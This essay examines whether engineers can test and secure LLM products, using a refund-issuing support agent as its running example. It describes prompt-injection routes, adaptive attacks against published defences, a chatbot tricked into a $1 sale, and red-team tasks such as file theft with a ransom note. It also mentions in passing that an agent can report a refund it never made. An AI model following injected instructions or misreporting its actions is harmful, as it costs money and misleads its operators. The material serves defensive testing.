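# Do the engineers who build AI products know how to test and secure them?

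## What has to be tested in a product built on a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest models. Many others pay for access and build products on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and software that sorts mail or answers customers. The engineers and teams who make these products, called builders here, can draw on a long tradition of software testing, in which the tester fixes an input, works out the correct output and checks that the program produces it. That procedure doesn't suit a product built on a model well, because the same email can get two differently worded replies that are both acceptable. Anyone who can get text in front of the model can also try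 to steer it. These difficulties lead to the complaint that most builders do not know how to test what they ship, especially against deliberate attack.

### One email, from inbox to refund

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to handle its support inbox. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. This is an ordinary design; OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives sample code for a customer-service assistant with functions to track orders and start refunds.

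A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

1. The shop's code fetches the email and joins it to the shop's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which set out the refund policy and the tone to take. It adds a description of the functions, or tools, that the model may ask for.
2. The code sends this combined text to the model. What comes back is also text: a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order.
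3. The code runs the lookup in the shop's database, adds the order record to the text and sends everything to the model again.
4. The model returns a request to refund $40. The code passes it to the payment system, and money moves.
5. The model returns a reply to the customer. The code emails it and stops.

The model turns text into text and never touches the database or the payment system. Ordinary code around it, called the harness, supplies its context, reads its output and carries out its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that people in the field still use "harness" in narrower and wider senses. The wider sense, which covers everything in the product except the model, is more useful for testing.

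An LLM application is any software that sends text to a language model and uses the output. An agent is an LLM application in which the model chooses actions over several steps, as it does here with the lookup and then the refund. If the shop used the model only to label emails as angry or calm, it would have an LLM application but not an agent, and a wrong label could at worst send an email to the wrong folder.

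### What an attacker can do with the same email

An attacker could include instructions to the assistant in the email complaining about the kettle. The instructions could be worded as if the shop's staff had written them and call for a far larger refund than the policy allows. Step 1 puts them in the same text as the policy. If the model then outputs a request for the larger refund and the harness carries it out, the attacker gets the money without breaking into anything.

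This is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the builder's or the user's. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls it direct when the attacker is the system's main user and enters the text themselves, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or other source that the system later takes in. A customer who writes to the assistant to cheat it is making a direct attack. The attack is indirect if a dishonest seller hides instructions in a product description, which the assistant retrieves along with an innocent customer's order. Whether an attack is direct depends on who counts as the user. If the shop's staff use the assistant to get through their inbox, the cheating customer's email is also an indirect attack.

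A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. NIST treats jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack, but the difference matters to the shop because a model that withstood every known jailbreak could still pay a refund to the wrong person. No model developer trains a model to refuse refunds in general, since issuing them is the assistant's job.

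Builders usually add guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that block some inputs, outputs or actions. OpenAI's guide describes several that would suit the shop: a second model that screens incoming messages for attacks, limits on message length, and a risk rating for each tool, so that a large refund waits for human approval. An attacker can reword an attack until the screening model no longer recognises it, but rewording doesn't get around a rule that holds every refund above $100 for approval, because that rule depends only on the amount.

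### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Security engineers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a gap in it, and the database works out the query's structure before the visitor's text goes into the gap. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this fix depended on SQL having a grammar, which lets a parser separate code from data, and not on getting better at spotting malicious queries.

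Natural language has no such grammar, and a model has no gap for the email. The system prompt, email and order record arrive as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the next token from all of them. Builders and model developers use tags to label parts of the sequence as system instructions or tool output, and model developers train their models to give the system instructions more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

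In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) help explain why the labels fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage had. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave an open-weight OpenAI model a conversation that included stretches of the model's own reasoning, and tagged all of it as coming from the user. The style of the reasoning passages outweighed the tag, and the classifier gave them an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being the user's text.

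The same measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the text and 70% when it measured the most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment. When they reworded one type of injected text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist these attacks better.

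Could training ever close the hole completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that it cannot within a standard model. One step of the proof asks how well any detector could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. With trusted and untrusted text equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

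P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of the two kinds of text lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At a TV of 0.9 the best conceivable detector still mislabels one item in twenty. Only at exactly 1 does the error vanish. A further step is that an attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways, while training covers finitely many.

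The proof depends on the overlap. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, because the word "refund" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it appears in the policy or in the email. Deeper in the network, where representations take the surrounding text into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than derive it, though measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption reasonable. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed or cover designs in which a program outside the model, such as the shop's $100 rule, decides what to authorise. So the proof rules out a perfectly trustworthy model of the standard kind, but not a product that limits what a fooled model can do.

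Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives roughly the same advice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, one of its technical directors, contrasts language models with databases. It describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. He thinks nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, so he advises builders to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do.

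Unlike a SQL database, the assistant is supposed to follow some of the instructions in the data it reads. "Please refund my kettle" is an instruction from an untrusted stranger, but ignoring it would make the product useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, partly because a more selective policy has to find the instructions in the data and then decide which to follow.

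### Does it work, and can someone abuse it?

An evaluation runs a model or an LLM application on many inputs and scores the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines one for a product much like this one, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A language model grades the reply for empathy and for a clear explanation. Ordinary code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns. It also checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, because an agent can report a result that isn't in the database.

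Some parts of the product can be tested with conventional methods. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an LLM application into an outer shell of ordinary code, a middle layer that assembles the prompts, and the model at the core. Conventional tests work well on the shell. For example, a refund function should reject a negative amount, whatever the model outputs. Behaviour becomes less predictable towards the core, and many faults spread between layers, as when a formatting error in the shell produces a garbled prompt and the model responds to it.

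An assistant could pass all of these tests and still pay a thief, because every input so far came from an honest customer. Testing whether someone can abuse the product requires red teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. The red teamer tries different wordings, hides text in attachments and order notes, and succeeds if the database ends up with a refund that the policy forbids. A good average score is little reassurance, because a single forbidden refund counts as a successful attack. How many attempts are enough is a separate statistical question. NIST cautions that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck would find.

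Two cases in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, call for different kinds of test. In the first, an airline's chatbot told a customer something that contradicted the company's bereavement policy, and a Canadian court made the airline pay him $812.02. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and routine questions about company policy would probably have exposed the fault. In the second, a customer manoeuvred a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. Finding that fault takes a tester who deliberately tries to trick the chatbot.

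The two kinds of testing can also conflict. A model that does not follow an instruction hidden in an email may have correctly treated it as content, or it may have ignored the passage altogether. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) observes that the usual attack benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases. If a customer forwards a suspicious message and asks whether the shop really sent it, the assistant has to discuss the instructions in that message without following them. An assistant that silently skips them gets a perfect security score without helping the customer.

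The builder is best placed to write the evaluations, because the builder knows the refund policy. The company's security team, if it has one, can attack the assembled product before release. The company that trained the model tests it for jailbreaks and general susceptibility to injection, but it has never seen this shop's tools or rules. Outside testers, working on contract or for a bug bounty, attack the finished product and have no attachment to its design. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties in an example where a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the application developer for guardrails, input validation and access to data. The platform that hosts the system has to keep each customer's processes isolated from the others', and the company that deploys the chatbot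 has to decide which data it may access. If the parties haven't agreed on these responsibilities in advance, CoSAI expects them to blame one another.

### Knowledge, practice and outcome

Because so many people share the work, the complaint that engineers cannot test AI products contains several claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

- **Knowledge:** builders do not know how to test. The best evidence would be performance. Give engineers the refund assistant with a known weakness and see how many find it, and how many believe that a filter on incoming mail has fixed it. Surveys are easier to run but record what people think they know. David C reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications wrongly take prompt injection to be conceptually similar to SQL injection. That comes from his conversations with colleagues, so it identifies a misconception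 without showing how common it is.
- **Practice:** builders do not test. Code repositories can show which tests a team wrote and whether any of them imitates an attacker. They say nothing about a red team that the company hired for a week and whose findings it kept private.
- **Outcome:** the products are insecure as a result. Authorised attacks on finished products bear on this directly, and incident records less so. Practitioners put prompt injection first on the OWASP foundation's 2026 list of risks although, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports, a ranking by recorded incidents alone would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard. Victims who never noticed would produce the same low count.

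A team can understand prompt injection thoroughly, test for months and still ship an insecure product if it lets the model authorise refunds unchecked, because the weakness lies in the model and no test removes it, while a team that knows very little can ship a fairly safe one if its software caps refunds by default. Better defaults protect even programmers who have never heard of an attack, and SQL injection is a partial precedent. According to David C, it appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and approaches.

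## What must a tester know that ordinary software testing does not teach?

A tester of the shop's support assistant starts by asking who would want to misuse it and what they would gain. These questions aren't specific to language models, and security engineers call the answers a threat model. A dishonest customer wants a bigger refund than the policy allows. A seller on the site might want the home addresses of a rival's customers. Someone who has never bought anything could try for either, or for an offensive reply to post online.

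Next the tester lists every route by which text from these people can reach an action. The sources to check, according to OWASP's *AI security testing*, include user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

| Where the text enters | Who can write it | What an attacker might try for | How the test detects success |
|---|---|---|---|
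| Email body | Anyone | A refund above the policy limit | Payment records |
| Attached receipt | Anyone | A refund for an item the customer never bought | Payment records, compared with the order |
| Delivery note on an order | Any customer | A reply containing another customer's address | Search of outgoing mail for a fake address placed in the database |
| Product description | Any seller | A copy of the order sent to the seller | Log of outgoing mail |

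A filter on incoming mail does not check the delivery note or the product description, because the assistant fetches both from the shop's own database.

OWASP recommends pairing each attack with a detection method, as the last column does, to automate as much of the test as possible. In one of its examples, a support ticket contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to fetch the main database password and put it in the reply. The paired check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside. When an attack aims to trigger an action, OWASP considers it more effective to look for that action than to scan the model's wording.

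### Running the attacks

Before attacking anything, the tester confirms that the shop's controls work under normal conditions. Otherwise nobody can tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. The tester sends a $5,000 request directly to the refund function, bypassing the model. If the function issues the refund, the $100 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, and an injection can override it. The tester also requests $99.99, $100 and $100.01 to check that the limit matches the policy exactly. Any good software tester would include those three requests, but someone with a security background would also try ten refunds of $99 to the same customer.

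Public collections and testing tools supply generic attacks, but many of these try to extract things like weapon recipes, which matter little to a shop. The tester has to tailor the attacks to the shop's own business. For example, one email might look like a note from the returns department saying that a manager has already approved the refund. Each attack also needs variants that use synonyms, different formatting or encoded text to try to get past the filters. Some attacks work only over several messages. OWASP warns that a model can refuse at the first message and comply by the tenth, so a suite of single emails would miss these attacks.

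Ordinary cases belong in the same suite. "Please ignore my last email, the kettle works after all" is an honest message that looks like an injection. If the filter blocks it, the shop may pay a refund the customer no longer wants.

A test attack also has to reach the model by the same route as a real one. Pasting an email attack straight into the prompt skips the mail filter and any code that cleans up the email. For the product description, OWASP advises confirming that the system retrieves the doctored text before testing how the model responds to it. Otherwise, a perfect score may only mean that the model never received the attack. Testers should use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product, and repeat each case because the output varies from run to run.

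A single success rate for a whole test suite hides differences between its tasks. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and emailing a ransom demand. The average success rate of 57% described neither risk well, and CAISI suggests looking at each task separately. The shop would likewise report forbidden refunds and rude replies separately.

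AI products are harder to repair than ordinary software, where an engineer can usually trace a failed test to a line of code. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the cause of a failure in an AI product may lie in billions of model parameters, trained on data the builder never saw. The shop can reword its system prompt, add a filter or, more reliably, tighten the refund function.

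The tester then repeats the attack that worked, along with new variants and all the ordinary cases. The variants are needed because a team that edits its prompt until every attack on a list fails has tuned the product to that list. CAISI guarded against a similar error by developing its attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measuring them on others. Every later change to the prompt or the model requires another full run, because an edit meant only to make the replies friendlier could also make the assistant more generous with refunds.

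### No correct answer to compare with

In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test passes or fails. Arithmetic is the oracle for a function that adds sales tax, but thousands of different emails would do as a reply to an annoyed customer, and two people may disagree about which ones. The difficulty of judging such outputs is called the oracle problem. Terragni adds a practical reason why it has become more common. Teams that trained their own models had to collect labelled examples and could test on some of them. A team that rents a ready-made model doesn't need labelled examples to build its product, so it usually has none to test with.

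Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, lets a tester check a system without knowing the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the two outputs. Suppose the assistant refunds $40 for the cracked kettle. If the tester rewords the complaint, the refund should still be $40. If the tester changes the price on the order from $40 to $80, the refund should double. To test for injection, the tester can add the seller's hidden instructions to the product description and check that the refund stays the same. Each of these checks can be run on any number of generated emails without anyone writing a correct reply for each one.

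Terragni's group put 36 relations into a program and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models that are now old. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 of these failures by hand and judged only about 62% to be real. False failures can occur because rewording accidentally changes the meaning or because the program that compares two texts makes a mistake. The shop avoids most of the comparison problem because a refund is a number. It still has to check the rewording, since "arrived cracked" and "has a crack" make different claims about whose fault the crack is. A metamorphic test also passes if the assistant makes the same mistake both times, such as by refusing every refund.

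A tester can also run the same case many times and set a rule for the whole batch. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues call this an aggregated oracle in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*. They suggest strict rules for security, where one violation fails the batch, and pass rates for qualities such as politeness. The tester might send the kettle email 20 times and require that no run refunds more than $40 and that at least 18 replies are polite.

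Dobslaw and colleagues show why a single run can mislead. They asked an agent to create a set of flashcards in an Android app, ten times with each of two models. It succeeded once with GPT-3.5 and nine times with the newer GPT-4o. A tester who ran each version once could have seen the weaker one succeed and the stronger one fail. Changing the model helped here, but Dobslaw and colleagues point out that it can also break something that used to work.

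Ten runs are still very few. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61%. The strict rule has the same problem, because an assistant that pays a forbidden refund in 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of completing ten runs without a mistake.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is

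1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends a hundred emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The tester faces the reverse problem, having seen no successes and wanting to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to take the highest rate at which a clean result would still turn up one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

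p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean runs, the answer is about 3%. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of clean runs needed to reach 10%, 1% and 0.1%. These appear below with two other cases.

| Clean runs | Highest success rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 more tries at that rate |
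|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Practically certain |
| 29 | 10% | Practically certain |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The figure for ten runs means that ten runs are too few to tell a flawless agent from one that goes wrong a quarter of the time, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) explains. It does not mean that the attack probably works that often. The paper also warns against counting runs that a person has supervised. If the shop's staff approve every refund and reject the bad ones, a month without a bad refund is evidence about the staff and gives the shop little reason to let the assistant work alone.

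The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on which rates the tester is comparing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful output. If the true rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%, this result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so the tester learns almost nothing. As models get better at resisting attacks, builders therefore need more runs to measure the remaining rate of harmful output.

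The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 model failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Under the bound, the success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, which they may well not be. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against the same model 2% of the time after 15 attempts.

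Independence is a strong assumption too. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, that chance would have passed 98% by the 20th. The 17.8% is probably an average over scenarios in which the attack works easily and others in which it hardly ever works. A tester should therefore apply the formula to one attack in one setting, not to an average over the whole suite. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a rate measured in one product may be badly wrong for another.

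Running thousands of attacks need not cost much. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an AI assistant, trying to make it leak a secret. None succeeded, and the model fees came to $500. At that price, 3,000 runs of one attack on the shop's assistant would cost $250. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

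### Why the bound does not cover an attacker who adapts

The bound assumes that future attacks come from the same pool as the ones the tester tried. A real attacker sends one version, looks at the reply, changes the wording and keeps whatever got further. Suppose the tester's collection holds 1,000 wordings, and exactly one of them works every time. The measured success rate is 0.1%, which sounds safe, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it in every email. Running the collection again, however many times, would confirm the 0.1% but wouldn't make the shop any safer or test wordings the tester never thought of.

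CAISI found that the strongest existing attack on a model from October 2024 succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that red teamers wrote after studying the model succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three settings for which the team had not designed them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Current models are harder to fool, but testing them with a fixed list of attacks still measures only their resistance to those attacks.

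Kaur's calculations suggest that a tester should improve the attacks before adding more runs. If a red team breaks into 90% of weak products and 10% of sound ones, its failure to break into the shop's assistant is nine times as likely if the assistant is sound as if it is weak. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence on whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If a team breaks into 90% of all products, weak or sound, its failure provides no evidence. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and few clients know the real ones for the team they hire. The shop could get a rough idea by first giving the team a copy of the assistant with a known weakness.

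### When another model does the scoring

A tester can check payment records to see whether a refund went through, but no database shows whether a reply was misleading. Builders often use a second language model, called a judge, to answer such questions. The judge misses some bad replies, which lowers its sensitivity (the share of bad replies it flags), and flags some good ones, which lowers its specificity (the share of good replies it lets pass).

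Take 1,000 replies, of which 2% are really bad, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged replies, about 27%, are really bad. The judge is right about most replies, but good replies are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flagged replies that are bad to only 29%, while 99.5% specificity would raise it to 79%.

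The raw score misleads as well. The judge reports a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. If the team then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%, and the team may conclude that its work achieved little. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978. In terms of failures, it reads

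true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's numbers this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

To use the formula, the team has to measure the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of replies and comparing their labels with the judge's. When failures are rare, the sample has to be large, because a small error in the judge's specificity changes the result considerably. If specificity were 96% instead of 95%, the same 6.7% would imply a true failure rate of 3.1%, and at 94% it would imply 0.8%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 replies that people have labeled good. Measuring sensitivity takes bad replies, which are rare in ordinary traffic, so the team may have to collect or write them specially. Lee and colleagues' method allows the calibration sample to contain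 a different share of failures from the live traffic, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

For a small shop, the judge may be more useful for sorting than for measuring. A person who reads the 67 flagged replies finds 18 of the 20 bad ones without reading the other 933. In security tests, a judge that reads the whole exchange also reads the attacker's email, which can contain instructions for the judge, so checking payments and outgoing mail directly is safer where possible.

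### Which skills are new?

Much of this work is familiar to people who already test or attack software. For the outer code, Ma and colleagues recommend the usual tests of single functions, connections between components, and performance under load. Other methods have the same purpose as before but need a new measure. One is test coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. One kettle email might execute nearly every line of the shop's harness and still reveal very little about how the model handles other emails. Ma and colleagues propose measuring how many kinds of request the tests include and how much their wording varies.

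Security testers routinely look for permitted steps that combine into something forbidden. Bishop Fox's *You're Pen Testing AI Wrong*, from a company that sells AI penetration tests, argues that automated prompt checks during development miss attacks that depend on context. One of the company's consultants found a safety rule saying that children should not play with fire and asked the model to rewrite it for adults. The model produced "You should play with fire." Some attacks work once and never again, so Bishop Fox's testers keep full transcripts and explain why the attack worked. OWASP wants findings to include an attack's success rate as well as the steps to reproduce it.

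A rough division of the skills looks like this:

| Skill | Usual background | On the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the limits of ordinary code | Software testing | Refund requests just below and above $100 |
| Turning a policy into test cases | Software testing | Honest complaints with known orders |
| Rerunning the suite after a change | Software testing | Every prompt edit and model update |
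| Threat modelling | Security testing | The seller who wants a rival's customer list |
| Tracing untrusted input to an action | Security testing | Delivery notes and product descriptions |
| Combining permitted steps into an attack | Security testing | Ten refunds of $99 |
| Writing and adapting attacks in ordinary language | New to both | A fake note from the returns department |
| Testing without a known correct output | New to both | Reworded complaints, pass rates for politeness |
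| Working out what clean runs rule out | New to both | 3,000 runs to get below 0.1% |
| Measuring the judge's errors | New to both | 49 false alarms among 67 flagged replies |

Ordinary software testing and AI testing overlap. Security testers who write phishing emails already know something about persuasive wording, and some software testers have used metamorphic tests for years. Terragni mentions Google, Meta and NASA among the organisations that have applied them. But testers of ordinary products now need such methods routinely, which is new.

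Several of the skills in the last four rows have long been used in other fields. Kaur traces the bound for clean runs to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and compares it with the way medicine learned to plan drug trials. The judge correction applies equally to diagnostic tests for disease. An engineer who knows some statistics could learn both in an afternoon. Writing attacks that fool a current model takes much more practice, and Bishop Fox warns that what works today might not work next week.

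## What do developers and security staff say they know?

Most of the large surveys on these skills go to security staff rather than developers, and many of those staff may never have worked on a product built on a language model. Companies that sell security tools, certificates or training often sponsor these surveys. Developers' own accounts come mainly from interview studies, which involve far fewer people but cover particular products and decisions.

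### Security staff on prompt injection

In September 2026 the publisher O'Reilly, which sells technical books and online courses, surveyed 209 security professionals about AI. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, Markovic (2026) reports in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was among the main concerns of 49%, and the same share worried about colleagues who trust unchecked AI output. In *The State of AI Security*, O'Reilly's Mike Loukides (2026) considers the 11% low and cites research that found hidden text meant to fool AI in about 1% of résumés.

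O'Reilly asked about AI risks of every kind, so its results don't show that security staff fail to understand prompt injection. A company whose employees use chatbots, but which has built nothing on a model itself, has good reason to worry about leaks first. The practitioners who put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's 2026 list were ranking only the risks of LLM applications.

O'Reilly also asked about agents in particular, and respondents worried most about agents that have excessive permissions or no obvious owner. Excessive permissions allow an injected email to cause a forbidden refund, so some of these respondents may understand the danger well but describe it in terms of permissions rather than injection.

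Respondents' worries don't closely match their experience either. In the past year, 55% had encountered phishing emails written with AI, more than any other AI-powered attack, yet only a quarter listed them as a top concern. Loukides suspects that people have got used to phishing, since employees routinely train for it and filters catch much of it.

O'Reilly had asked more directly about skills in a security survey that 1,322 of its customers completed in August 2024. *The State of Security in 2024* (Loukides, 2024) reports that 33.9% of the 419 respondents on security teams (about 142 people) saw a shortage of AI skills, particularly around vulnerabilities such as prompt injection. O'Reilly's press release attributed this figure to tech professionals in general, but it excludes the other 903 respondents, who may have included engineers building AI products. About a quarter of the 419 were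 managers or heads of security, and only seven (1.7%) were penetration testers, whose job is to attack systems.

Those 142 people were naming skills in short supply, not estimating how many engineers have them. Suppose the online shop employs 50 engineers and needs two who can attack its support assistant. If only one can, the shop has a shortage. Training a second would end the shortage, though the other 48 still couldn't do the work. So the share of companies with a shortage is a poor guide to the share of engineers who lack the skill.

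More respondents saw a shortage in cloud security (38.9%) than in AI, although companies had been renting cloud servers for many years by then. Fewer named forensics (30.8%) and red teaming (26.0%). Loukides expects expertise in both to stay scarce because it requires a solid grounding and constant updating. Testing AI products against attack requires the same, so some shortage would probably persist even if most builders learned the basics.

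### Sponsors with something to sell

Loukides gave his 2024 report the subtitle "It's About Training". Part of his case is that 40.1% of respondents chose better security awareness training as the step that would most improve their company's security, well ahead of more staff, better risk management or better tools. But awareness training teaches all employees to recognise threats such as phishing, and it wouldn't teach a builder how to test an agent. O'Reilly, which sells courses, also chose the survey questions and the headline, though nothing suggests that it altered any answers. Loukides himself doubts that people who fill in surveys are typical of the security community, which tends to be private.

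Netskope (2026), a security vendor, reports what its respondents considered the biggest barrier to securing AI. Business pressure to adopt AI faster than security can follow came first (34%), followed by skill gaps (25%) and older tools that can't interpret AI-specific threats (21%). Netskope sells newer tools, so it would probably have benefited more if older tools had ranked first. The share of companies with a skills gap could be higher than 25%, because a company can have a serious gap and still find business pressure the bigger obstacle.

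Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that he ran with Sounil Yu. They, too, most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, which surprised Zeltser. Security features from AI and cloud providers came next, followed by controls built in-house and then products made specifically for AI security.

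Relying on existing tools could reflect ignorance or good judgement. An engineer who uses ordinary access control to cap refunds understands prompt injection well, but would give Zeltser the same answer as one who mistakenly expects an ordinary web filter to stop it. Zeltser thinks it sensible to start with existing tools but advises companies to check what those tools cover.

*AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that security leaders around the world feel less prepared for attacks on AI systems than for any other threat the consultancy PwC asked them about. This is only a ranking, so they may still feel fairly well prepared for such attacks.

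By far the largest survey is from ISC2 (2025), an association that certifies security professionals, which questioned 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June 2025. According to the news outlet MeriTalk, 59% reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams. For the first time, ISC2 published no estimate of how many workers the profession lacks, because respondents considered missing skills a bigger problem than missing staff. If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 59% would be under one percentage point. But the figure covers security skills in general, so a team short of cloud specialists counts towards it even if it knows how to test and secure AI products.

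### Developers on their own agents

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. The developers had built agents for customer support, IT and other uses. Each ranked five risks to their product by importance, then took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped out its causes, its consequences and the controls against each. This exercise is harder to bluff through than a survey question, so the interviews are better evidence of what developers know.

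Several of the developers understood the main weaknesses of agents. One said that the rules given to an agent "are not really constraints", because the agent can break them. Another made sure that an agent never used a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the searches could have leaked the data. A developer whose agent handles bank transactions wanted to protect every step from prompt injection. Others had the agent ask for confirmation before deleting a policy, or designed its actions so that users could undo them. These measures limit the damage that a fooled model can do, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends.

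Some had worked this out with little help. One developer described having "zero resources available", and another missed senior colleagues to ask, because so few people had built agents before. Lee and colleagues counted how many developers raised each difficulty or risk, including these:

| What developers raised | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Models are inaccurate, and errors build up over many steps | 19 |
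| Controls behave inconsistently, often because they rely on a model too | 17 |
| An agent may leak personal or proprietary information | 14 |
| Agents are too new for mature controls to exist | 13 |
| Agents expose connected tools and data to attack or damage | 10 |
| Assessing an agent's risks is difficult | 10 |
| Agents are too new for established practices or expertise | 9 |

Some of the 26 developers not counted among the nine in the last row may also have lacked expertise they needed, but spent the hour on other subjects. Each interview began with three broad principles that the developer had picked from a list as the most concerning for their product. A developer who picked fairness, accountability and transparency had less reason to talk about attackers than one who picked privacy and security.

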